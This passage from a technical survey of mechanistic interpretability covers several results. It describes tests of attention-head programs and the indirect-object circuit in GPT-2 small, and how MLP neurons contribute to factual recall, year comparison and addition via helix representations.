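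A better test is to run the model with programs in place of the real attention patterns. Hayes and colleagues started with the heads that the programs fit best. When they replaced a quarter of the heads, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by as little as 16% on average. When they replaced 30–40%, accuracy on six sets of multiple-choice questions did not fall significantly.

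However, the heads replaced first were mostly ones that attend to the first token and do little. In TinyLlama, setting heads to zero raised perplexity no more than replacing them with programs did, up to about a quarter of all heads. In GPT-2 small, accuracy on the questions was nearly the same under both treatments until about half of the heads were gone, so accuracy is weak evidence about whether the programs are right. Perplexity is better evidence, because in GPT-2 small and Llama 3B, zeroing heads raised it more than programs did at every level tested, and programs of the wrong type raised it by over 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads. Each head kept its own OV matrix, so the programs explain where heads attend but not what they write.

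### The same head on other text

Kamath and colleagues label each head by what it does on the prompt under study, but they expect it to do other things too. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with an interactive tool that shows how a head behaves across a large body of ordinary text. The tool finds the passages where a head attends most strongly, plots its queries, keys and outputs, and splits individual attention scores into feature pairs. By June 2026, it covered more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*).

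Some heads perform a broader function than the one they were named for. One induction head in Haiku attends from "gleam" at the end of a line of verse to the line break after "dream". Its query and key match on the vowel sound instead of the token, and its OV matrix then copies the line break, as in literal induction.

The head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions attended most strongly in passages that were not multiple-choice questions. In sentiment classification and dialogue, as in multiple-choice questions, it attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and copied it to a position where the model was about to produce such content. The features differed each time, but the head's key weights mapped many of them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is one general behaviour, but they are not fully convinced, partly because they have no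 description of it precise enough to test on every passage.

Other heads do several unrelated things. Earlier work had identified an early head in Haiku that tracks the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also attends from the second part of a long word to the first ("ability" to "interpret") and from the last three digits of a year to the initial 1. The queries, keys and outputs for the three behaviours form separate clusters. When the researchers tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had revealed.

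Attention heads in translation models can also have several functions. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports that heads 18.6 and 18.14 in EuroLLM 1.7B each serve several relations between words, language pairs and grammatical phenomena. Naming such a head after only one of these would be misleading, and removing it to test one function would disturb the others.

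A description of a head can also pass a controlled test and still cover only part of what the head does. Luger and colleagues suspected that one head in the middle layers of Haiku attends to places that do not belong together. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, although one city is foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city. The head's weights fit this pattern. A country's query points away from the keys of its own cities (average cosine similarity −0.47) and is unrelated to those of cities elsewhere (+0.01).

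On ordinary text the pattern was much less clear. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" put 87% of its attention on an unrelated word, "a". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambian features at the "a". The later head then read those features through its keys. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention to 8%, as the description predicts. But other passages involved no places, or only places from the same region, and the researchers concluded that they had isolated only one part of what the head does.

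## A full example: how GPT-2 small picks the right name

Wang and colleagues found their circuit for the Mary and John task by working backwards from the answer. They started with the heads that change the logits directly, then looked for the heads those depend on, and continued until they reached heads that respond to the words of the prompt. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of prompts. The average difference is 3.56 logits, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The right name's average probability is only 49%, since many other words can follow "gave a drink to".

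Results vary a lot around these averages. The standard deviation of the logit difference is about 40% of the mean, and the researchers say in their companion post, *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object*, that they have no good explanation for it. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* (2024) reports results for all 9 million prompts that the templates allow when the giver's name comes first. The model failed on a notable share of the names, including Lisa. The circuit therefore describes what GPT-2 small does on average, not necessarily on every prompt.

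### The heads that write the answer

In the first round, Wang and colleagues patched each head's direct path to the logits at the final "to", using activations from prompts with three unrelated names. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

The first three heads, which the researchers called name movers, attend mostly to the right name, with an average weight of 0.59. The researchers guessed that these heads copy whichever name they attend to. On 500 prompts, the more a head attended to a name, the more its output raised that name's logit (correlation above 0.81). To check that the heads copy names in general, the researchers took the residual vector $x$ at a name, just after the first MLP layer, and computed $x W_{OV} W_U$, which gives the logits the head would write if it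 attended only to that name. The name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with under 20% for an average head.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to the names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to, which works against the right answer. With the sign of the OV matrix reversed, they pass the same copying test 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculated that these "negative name movers" make the model less confident, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

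In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied head 10.7 on ordinary text and found a more general explanation. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has just occurred. Head 10.7 responds to that prediction by attending back to "love" and lowering its logit, which makes "war" more likely. Both steps are visible in the weights. For 96% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the query is the token's unembedding vector, the head's highest attention score goes to that token. For 85% of tokens, attending to the token makes its logit one of the ten that fall most.

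McDougall and colleagues then deleted everything head 10.7 does except these two steps, and the head kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. In the Mary and John task, the name movers write "Mary" at the final position, and the negative heads react to it as they would to any other copied word. This makes the correct answer less likely here, but 10.7 improves the model's predictions over ordinary text.

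### The heads that steer the name movers

The name movers need information about which name to attend to. Their values seem to carry just the name, and their keys at "Mary" cannot contain this information because the model computes them before either name has occurred twice. Wang and colleagues therefore looked at the queries, which the model computes at the final "to".

Patching the paths into those queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When all four were patched at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers called the four heads S-inhibition heads because they normally reduce attention to the subject of the sentence. The four heads attend from the final "to" mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51.

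These heads could be passing on two things. One is the repeated name itself, which the researchers call the token signal. The other is where that name first occurred, which they call the position signal. Both normally point to the same name, so the researchers wrote prompts in which they disagree. They took the S-inhibition heads' outputs from each altered prompt and inserted them into the run on the clean one:

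| Prompt that supplies the outputs | Token signal | Position signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John …, John gave (clean) | Original | Original | 3.55 |
| When Alice and Bob …, Bob gave | Unrelated name | Original | 2.45 |
| When John and Mary …, Mary gave | Reversed | Original | 1.77 |
| When John and Mary …, John gave | Original | Reversed | −0.99 |
| When Bob and Alice …, Bob gave | Unrelated name | Reversed | −1.96 |
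| When Mary and John …, Mary gave | Reversed | Reversed | −3.16 |

The two effects roughly add up. Let $p$ be 1 if the position signal is original and −1 if it is reversed, and let $t$ be the same for the token signal, with 0 for an unrelated name. Then

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t ,$$

with an average error of about 7% of the normal logit difference. Reversing only the token signal still leaves "Mary" ahead. Reversing only the position signal puts "John" ahead, even though the heads still pass on "John" as the name to avoid.

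The S-inhibition heads mostly pass on a location, which the name movers then use to find the content. This was unexpected, because the simplest way to do the task is to pass on the name. A person would reason that John is giving the drink, so the answer is not "John". Induction heads, the best-known heads at the time, also work by copying a token's content. Wang and colleagues compare the location to a pointer in a computer program, which stores the address of a piece of data instead of the data.

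### Where the position signal comes from

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", but their output depends on where the first "John" is, so some other head must already have brought that information to the second. Wang and colleagues patched the paths from heads at the second "John" into the S-inhibition heads' values and found four that matter.

Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first, and the researchers called them duplicate-token heads. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to "went", the token after the first "John". Induction heads attend this way, so the researchers looked for the previous-token heads that 5.5 and 6.9 would depend on. They patched the paths into the keys of 5.5 and 6.9 at "went" and found two, 2.2 and 4.11.

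The researchers checked these roles on sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the preceding token more than any other heads. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for induction, and heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the current token. The heads therefore behave this way outside the task too.

To find out what the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on, the researchers replaced their outputs with those from prompts where the position signal was different. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves did. Using prompts with different names in the same places had less than 8% of that effect. The duplicate-token and induction heads therefore supply the position and almost nothing about the name. *InversionView* (2024) supports this using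 a model trained to write prompts that would give a head nearly the same output. For head 5.5, these prompts had varying names but kept the repeated name's earlier position the same. The S-inhibition heads presumably get the name from the second "John", where they attend.

Wang and colleagues did not determine how the heads encode the position. They expected the heads to encode the distance between the two occurrences of "John", because using S-inhibition outputs from prompts with extra text at the start barely changed the logit difference (3.57 instead of 3.56). *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that the encoding mostly depends on whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and".

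Kissane and colleagues got the idea from learned features. When they split the output of layer 5's heads into such features, three mattered for the logit difference, and all three seemed to respond to repeated names that had earlier stood next to "and". They then tested the idea without the features. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from prompts that had different names, and had extra text at the start and between the two occurrences of the name. They kept only the name's position before or after "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, where setting those outputs to zero counts as 0%. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%.

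Distance therefore cannot be the main signal. The remaining 43% could mean that "and" is only part of the signal, or that "alongside" partly provides the same signal. The test also left out the duplicate-token heads, which are in layers 0 and 3.

Induction heads are well suited to detecting this signal. The token after the first "John" is "and" in "John and Mary went" but "went" in "Mary and John went", so an induction head that attends to this token can detect whether the name came before or after "and". *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) independently describes features that do this by carrying "and" from the token after the first "John" to the second "John". Later features then use it to retrieve the name that follows "and".

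### The finished diagram

For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the circuit runs as follows:

1. At "Mary" and the first "John", the residual stream holds the names. No head in the circuit writes anything here.
2. At "went", heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend one token back and record that the preceding token was "John".
3. At the second "John", heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John". Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to "went", which they find through the record from step 2. All four write information about where "John" occurred before.
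4. At the final "to", heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 attend to the second "John" and copy across the position signal and the name.
5. Also at the final "to", heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 use this information to attend to "Mary" instead of "John", and they raise the logit of "Mary". Heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower it again, but by less.

That makes fifteen of the circuit's 26 heads. Three more, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, resemble the duplicate-token and induction heads, but their attention is more spread out. They act on the S-inhibition heads' keys at the second "John", and Wang and colleagues think they amplify the position signal. The other eight are backup name movers, which take over when the researchers remove the name movers. With everything outside the circuit set to average values, the model keeps 87% of its logit difference.

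### What the circuit leaves out

The circuit contains only attention heads. Wang and colleagues focused on them because only heads move information between positions, but they also tested the MLP layers by replacing their outputs with averages. Removing MLP layer 0 this way made the model prefer "John", the wrong name. Removing any one of the other eleven MLP layers had little effect, but removing all eleven together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model again preferred the wrong name.

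MLP layer 0 seems to extend the embedding that later components rely on. The other MLP layers must also contribute something, but testing them one at a time does not show what. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports the same pattern after further training of GPT-2 small on the task, when no single MLP layer except the first contributes significantly.

Wang and colleagues also could not say why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", or what effect normalisation has. They did not have time to check in the weights whether the duplicate-token heads copy position information. In their companion post, they add that each template probably uses a slightly different circuit, and that they may have found only the one that is most active on average.

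### Smaller and retrained models

GPT-2 small uses a chain of four stages for this simple task, from the previous-token heads to the name movers. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, tested whether a model trained only on this task needs a circuit that complex. In the paper's simplified version of the task, the prompt consists of two names, then one of them again, then a marker where the model must give the other name. The models have no MLP layers or normalisation, and their residual stream holds eight numbers at each position.

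A model with one layer and one head gives each of the two names a probability of about 50%. Adding a second head in the same layer raises accuracy to 100%. One head's output points mainly towards the sum of the two names, and the other's mainly towards the right name minus the wrong one. Adding the outputs cancels the wrong name:

$$(\text{Mary} + \text{John}) + (\text{Mary} - \text{John}) = 2\,\text{Mary} .$$

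The heads' roles are not fully separate, since the second head also adds some of the sum. Position matters in this model too, as accuracy drops to about 70% without position embeddings. Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each. In that model, the second head depends on the first mainly through its queries and keys, much as the name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads through their queries.

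Adhikari argues that circuits in large models may be more complicated than a task requires because those models learn many tasks at once. However, the small model's task is much easier, because the names are always in the same places and six names allow only 60 possible prompts. All 60 were in the training data, so perfect accuracy does not show that the model would handle a new prompt. Still, the result shows that the basic logic needs no MLP layers, so the MLP layers in GPT-2 small may be doing work that only natural text requires.

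Models of the same size can also differ in how many heads carry the answer. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that determines a model's answer to a task. They tested each set by replacing its outputs with those from a prompt with a different answer, then checking whether the model switched to that answer more than 90% of the time. They compared ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed. One run carried the answer in a single head and another in five, though their accuracies were similar (99% and 97%), so some details of a circuit depend on the random seed.

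### One circuit or several

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt to test whether different prompts use different circuits. Their method, ACC++, identifies the signals that make a head attend where it does. It splits the head's QK matrix into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key, and measures what each earlier component writes along each direction. It then removes the most important of these signals one by one until the attention weight falls below a cutoff. The removed signals become edges in the circuit, and the method repeats the process for the heads that wrote them. ACC++ needs only one run of the model and no counterfactual prompt.

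The researchers used 3,000 prompts, half with the giver's name first and half with the recipient's, and grouped the circuits by how many signals they shared. GPT-2 small's circuits formed two clearly separate groups that matched the order of the names, and the template's wording made no visible difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits grouped mainly by wording. Gemma-2 2B showed neither pattern clearly.

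The two groups in GPT-2 small differ in how head 9.9 finds the right name. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model labeled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6, one of the S-inhibition heads, writes a matching signal at the final "to", and 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two match. This adds to the account by Wang and colleagues, which leaves out the name movers' keys. A key at "Kelly" can show that the name comes second, though not which name will be repeated. When the recipient comes first, this signal cannot identify the right name, and 9.9 uses signals with vaguer labels, such as "structural or sequence-completing token".

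Franco and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 small uses different mechanisms depending on whether the repeated name came first or second. Their main evidence is that the signals reaching the query of head 9.9 point in roughly opposite directions in the two groups of prompts. But a single mechanism could also produce this, because the position signal has to take a different value for each order. Circuits with different edges can do the same job, so Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running each circuit on the other group's prompts before concluding that the mechanisms differ.

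The labels are also uncertain. For GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals had a description that a second language model could use to tell strong examples from random ones. ACC++ can show that an MLP layer wrote a signal that a head used, but not which earlier components caused the layer to write it.

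## Working out what the MLP layers contribute

In the Mary and John task, attention heads can copy the answer from the prompt, and the circuit that Wang and colleagues found has no MLP layers. But a model that continues "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple" has to get the answer from its weights, and in GPT-2 small the MLP layers have about twice as many weights as the attention heads. MLP layers also do most of the computation when GPT-2 small compares two years and when larger models add two numbers.

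### What a neuron reads and writes

A neuron has fixed input weights $r_u$, which are a column of $W_{\mathrm{in}}$, and a fixed output vector $w_u$. In GPT-2 its activation is

$$n_u = g(x \cdot r_u),$$

and it adds $n_u w_u$ to the residual stream. The dot product is large when the residual vector $x$ points along $r_u$, so the neuron responds to one pattern in what it reads. The prompt changes how much of $w_u$ the neuron adds, but never the direction of $w_u$. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare a neuron to a steering vector, which researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour, except that here the context decides when to add it.

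Because $x$ is a sum of earlier outputs $o_c$, the input to a neuron is a sum too. With the normalisation scale held fixed,

$$x \cdot r_u = \sum_c o_c \cdot r_u ,$$

so one can see which earlier components raised or lowered it. The division stops at the nonlinear function $g$. Suppose a neuron outputs whatever part of its input exceeds 1.5, and two heads each contribute 1. The activation is 0.5 with both heads and 0 with either one alone. Each head is necessary for the whole activation, so crediting each with half would be misleading.

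Llama, Qwen and many other current models use gated neurons, which have a second set of input weights $a_u$:

$$n_u = g(x \cdot a_u)\,(x \cdot r_u), \qquad g(t) = \frac{t}{1 + e^{-t}} .$$

For large positive $t$, $g(t)$ is close to $t$, and for large negative $t$ it is close to zero. The first factor therefore works as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor determines both the size and the sign of the activation:

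| Gate input $x \cdot a_u$ | After $g$ | Second input $x \cdot r_u$ | Activation | What the neuron adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.93 | 2 | 7.86 | A large amount of $w_u$ |
| 4 | 3.93 | −2 | −7.86 | A large amount of $-w_u$ |
| −4 | −0.07 | 2 | −0.14 | Almost nothing |
| −4 | −0.07 | −2 | 0.14 | Almost nothing |

In GPT-2, an MLP neuron's activation can't fall below about −0.17, so the neuron can push strongly in only one direction. A gated neuron, by contrast, can raise the logits of a set of tokens in one context and lower them in another.

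### Reading an output vector through the unembedding

Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the unembedding, $w_u W_U$, gives the amount by which the neuron raises each token's logit per unit of activation, before dividing by the normalisation scale $\sigma$. The neuron's direct contribution to a logit difference is $n_u\,(w_u \cdot d)/\sigma$, which is one term of direct logit attribution. For a gated neuron, both the highest and lowest values in $w_u W_U$ matter, because a negative activation raises the logits of the tokens with the lowest values.

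*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neuron 2760 of layer 28, that adds "John" when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it writes "John" by adding $-w_u$. An older automated description of the texts that activate this neuron does not mention John.

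Output vectors are harder to read in early layers because later components can transform an early neuron's output, whereas a late neuron at the final position writes almost directly to the logits. A neuron at an earlier position can affect the answer only if attention heads carry its output to the final position. The relevant list is then $w_u W_{OV} W_U$ instead of $w_u W_U$, and it differs from head to head. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) applied the logit lens to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, on prompts with one expected answer. The expected word had a probability near zero through layer 21, so reading those layers directly would have shown little about it.

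Shone and Dunlap therefore read output vectors with the J-lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method in July 2026. It uses Jacobians, matrices of derivatives that measure how a small change at one layer affects later activations, and averages them over many token positions to get one fixed matrix per layer. Some positions contribute very noisy derivatives. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes an improved version that fits a separate Jacobian to each group of similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings.

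### Recalling a fact

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". They call "Beats Music" the subject and treat the remaining words as the relation. For each model, they used about 1,200 such prompts that it completed correctly.

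Their first experiment blocked attention from the final position. To block attention between two positions, they set the attention scores for that pair to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weights zero. They did this in every head of nine neighbouring layers (five in GPT-J). Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the relation lowered it by 35–45%, and the most sensitive layers came earlier. Information about the relation therefore reaches the final position before information about the subject. Both figures are drops in probability. In Zhang and Nanda's tests, factual recall looked more concentrated when measured by probability than by logit difference.

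Next they looked at what the vector at the subject's last token contains by the time the final position attends to it. At each layer they multiplied that vector by the unembedding matrix, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and counted how many also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL include "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". The share of related tokens rises through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with about 4% for the average of the subject's token embeddings.

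MLP layers supply most of these associations. When Geva and colleagues zeroed the MLP outputs at the subject's last token in ten consecutive early layers, the share of related tokens in layer 40 fell by about 88%. Zeroing the attention outputs instead lowered it by less than 30%. Because zeroing ten layers is drastic, some of the fall could come from general damage to the vector. Geva and colleagues also warn that reading early vectors through the unembedding is only approximate. They doubt that this explains the whole rise in the share across layers, because it keeps increasing in the last few layers, where the approximation is better.

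The subject's vector now contains many facts, but only one answers the prompt. To find where the model selects it, Geva and colleagues summed the outputs of all heads in each layer at the final position and checked whether the highest-scoring token was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 XL, this was true in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts. The same check on MLP outputs found a match for 31.3%. The answer's average rank in the subject's own vector was about 1,000, so the heads were not just passing on the top-ranked token. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the figure for heads to 30.2%.

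The heads also depend on the early layers' processing of the subject. When Geva and colleagues gave later heads the subject's vector from an early layer, extraction fell by up to half. Some of the knowledge seems to be in the heads themselves. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, applying a single head's OV matrix to one of the subject's tokens is enough to put the answer among the ten highest-scoring tokens. In GPT-2 XL, 150 heads do this, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

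### Adding up partial answers

On this account, the final position uses the relation as a query and retrieves the matching fact from the subject. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found a less selective process in Pythia-2.8b. They split each head's direct contribution to the answer by source token and compared the part from the subject with the part from the relation.

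A head is a subject head if the subject's part of its contribution is, on average, more than ten times the relation's. Subject heads promote facts about the subject whatever the prompt asks for. For example, one still promotes "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". In relation heads, the relation's part is more than ten times the subject's. They promote many answers of the requested type, such as a range of countries, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads attend to both the subject and the relation, and promote both kinds of answer. The MLP layers at the final position behave much like relation heads. For "plays the sport of", their summed output promotes many sports, some of them more than the correct one.

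None of these contributions has to identify the answer alone. Here is an invented set of logit contributions for "The Colosseum is in the country of", with three candidate tokens:

| Source | Italy | Rome | Spain | Probability of "Italy" from this source alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3 | 3 | 0 | 49% |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2 | 47% |
| MLP layers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 42% |
| Sum | 6 | 3 | 3 | 91% |

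"Italy" is the only token in both the set of facts about the Colosseum and the set of country names. Each source alone gives "Italy" the same logit as a wrong answer, but when the sources are added together, "Italy" leads by 3 logits.

The table also shows that the measured contributions depend heavily on which wrong answer is used for comparison. The relation heads and MLP layers contribute nothing to the logit of "Italy" minus that of "Spain", but they contribute the entire difference when "Rome" replaces "Spain", and the subject heads then contribute nothing. Chughtai and colleagues make a similar point about the Mary and John circuit, which leaves out whatever makes the model produce a name at all.

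Chughtai and colleagues agree with the other account that early MLP layers attach many facts to the subject's last token before the model has read the relation, and that later heads carry some of those facts to the final position. The two accounts differ over how selective the heads are. If a head retrieved only facts that match the relation, the "basketball" head should stop raising the score of "basketball" when the question is about a country. In the additive account, the relation also directly raises the scores of a set of possible answers, rather than only selecting a fact.

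The 68.2% reported by Geva and colleagues does not rule out addition. They checked the combined output of all heads in a layer, where the right answer can rank first because one head raises facts about the subject while another raises countries. However, the separation between subject heads and relation heads in Pythia-2.8b is incomplete, since some subject heads depend on the relation through their attention weights. Patching the top relation heads did not lower performance on average, which supports the claim that they ignore the subject, but preliminary results suggest this is less true of larger models.

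Rana's experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct show late MLP layers raising an expected word even when the prompt forbids it. The prompts asked for a one-word answer and added an instruction such as not to use the word "Paris". On prompts where the model would otherwise have given the forbidden word with a probability of at least 80%, the last MLP layer added 12.4 to that word's logit when the model gave the word anyway and 9.7 when it avoided it. Attention in the same layer subtracted 0.8 and 1.2 respectively. These figures do not show how much the MLP layer raised competing words.

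To test where the instruction takes effect, Rana copied residual vectors from a run without the instruction into a run with it. Copying them at layers 20 to 27 raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38 on prompts where the model had obeyed. Copying them at early layers had no effect.

### Comparing two years

For "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should prefer a number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) tested this in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* on 10,000 prompts with different nouns and years. They added up the probabilities of all two-digit numbers above the start year's last two digits and subtracted the probabilities of the other two-digit numbers. The average difference was 81.7%, where 100% would mean that the model always gives a later year.

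The counterfactual prompts changed the last two digits of the start year to 01. A component that normally raises the logits of years after 32 then raises those of all years after 01, including many wrong ones, so patching its output into the clean run visibly worsens the model's answers. Path patching back from the logits identified MLP layers 8 to 11 and seven attention heads: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1. When every other component ran on the counterfactual prompt, the model kept 89.5% of its performance.

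The heads attend from the final position to the start year. Their outputs, read through the unembedding, raise "32" above every other token, although 32 is a wrong answer. Hanna and colleagues concluded that the heads use the direction for "32" to pass the start year on to the MLP layers. MLP layers 9 and 10 then raise the years after the start year. Layer 11 raises roughly the first fifty years after it, which in effect limits how long the war can last.

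MLP layer 8 raises the start year itself, as the heads do, so its output alone gives a poor idea of its role. Patching separate routes shows that it works mainly through the layers after it:

| MLP layer | Drop when patching its direct route to the logits | Drop when patching its routes through later MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

Hanna and colleagues then patched the 3,072 neurons of layer 10 one at a time and found that most had almost no effect. No single neuron can do the comparison, because its output vector is fixed. The neuron can raise a certain set of years more or less, but the set of right answers changes with the start year. Several neurons together can do it, as in this invented example:

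| Neuron | Years it raises | Activation if the start year is 20 | If it is 50 | If it is 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21–50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 51–80 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 81–99 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | | Raises 21–99 | Raises 51–99 | Raises 81–99 |

The real neurons are less regular, and some lower the scores of certain years. But the summed output of the ten most important neurons in layer 10 roughly matches the right pattern, and adding more neurons makes the cutoff sharper.

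How the neurons obtain the right activations is less clear. When Hanna and colleagues plotted the vectors that enter the MLP layers in two dimensions, the start years lay in order along a curve. The model does not seem to rely much on this ordering, since removing those two dimensions hardly changed its performance. Removing all information about the year that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs lowered the score only from 81.7% to 64.7%.

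The same components handle some other prompts. They recovered 98.8% of performance on "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", where YY is the start year, and 88.9% on a price range from $17YY to $17. For an increasing list of years they recovered 67.8%, which rose to 90.3% with MLP layer 7 and two more heads. GPT-2 small also uses the circuit after "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", where it wrongly gives later years. For "17YY is smaller than 17", where the circuit would have helped, the model uses other components and repeats YY. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between a memorised table and a general ability to compare numbers.

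### Adding two numbers

Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules of thumb in individual neurons, rather than one algorithm. In an invented example, 37 + 58, one neuron might respond when the sum is between 90 and 99 and raise the scores of all the answers in that range. Another might respond to a 7 and an 8 in the last digits and raise the score of every answer that ends in 5. Neither neuron identifies the sum alone, but 95 is the only answer that both raise, so it scores highest, as the correct answer did in the Colosseum example.

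Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied the same three models and proposed a single algorithm. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was right 80.5% of the time, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1 8B 98.0%. In GPT-J, the residual vectors for successive numbers contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, along with a part that grows steadily. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100 and modelled the vector for a number $a$ as a fixed matrix applied to

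$$\left(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right), \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100 .$$

With one period this describes a helix, a curve that goes round in circles while moving forwards. With four periods it has nine coordinates.

A model may not use every pattern present in its vectors, and GPT-2 small may not use the ordering of years in its own. To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a problem with a different first number and replaced the vector at that number with the helix's approximation of the original number's vector. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, while the real vector raised it by 8.34. An approximation from the nine directions along which the vectors vary most raised it by 6.13, and one from powers of $a$ raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such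 effect. Removing the helix's dimensions from the residual stream hurt performance about as much as removing the whole vector.

Addition on a circle amounts to adding angles, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the proposed method the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small models. For 37 + 58:

| Period | Angle of 37 | Angle of 58 | Sum of the angles | Answers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
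| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | Odd numbers |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | Multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | Numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 133.2° | 208.8° | 342° | 95 and 195 |

The steadily growing part can rule out 195. The circle with period 100 would then be enough in principle, but 95 and 96 are only 3.6° apart on it, so they are hard to distinguish. They are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2.

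Simply adding the two number vectors does not add the angles. That takes products of their coordinates:

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta .$$

A nonlinear layer can approximate such products, and a gated neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream as part of its normal operation. In GPT-J, which has plain neurons, Kantamneni and Tegmark describe these steps:

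1. The vectors at the two numbers represent $a$ and $b$ as helices.
2. A small set of heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies both helices to the last token.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 use them to build the helix for $a + b$.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27 read that helix and raise the logit of the answer.

Restoring 17 of the model's 448 heads had 80% of the effect of restoring them all. The MLP layers had most of the direct effect on the logits. In patching tests at the last token, the nine coordinates of the helix for $a + b$ worked better at some layers than 27 directions chosen by variance.

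The helix does not explain all of the models' arithmetic. It did better than the variance-based approximation for subtracting 23, but worse for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving $x - a = 0$. The models may also represent numbers in other ways that those tasks depend on.

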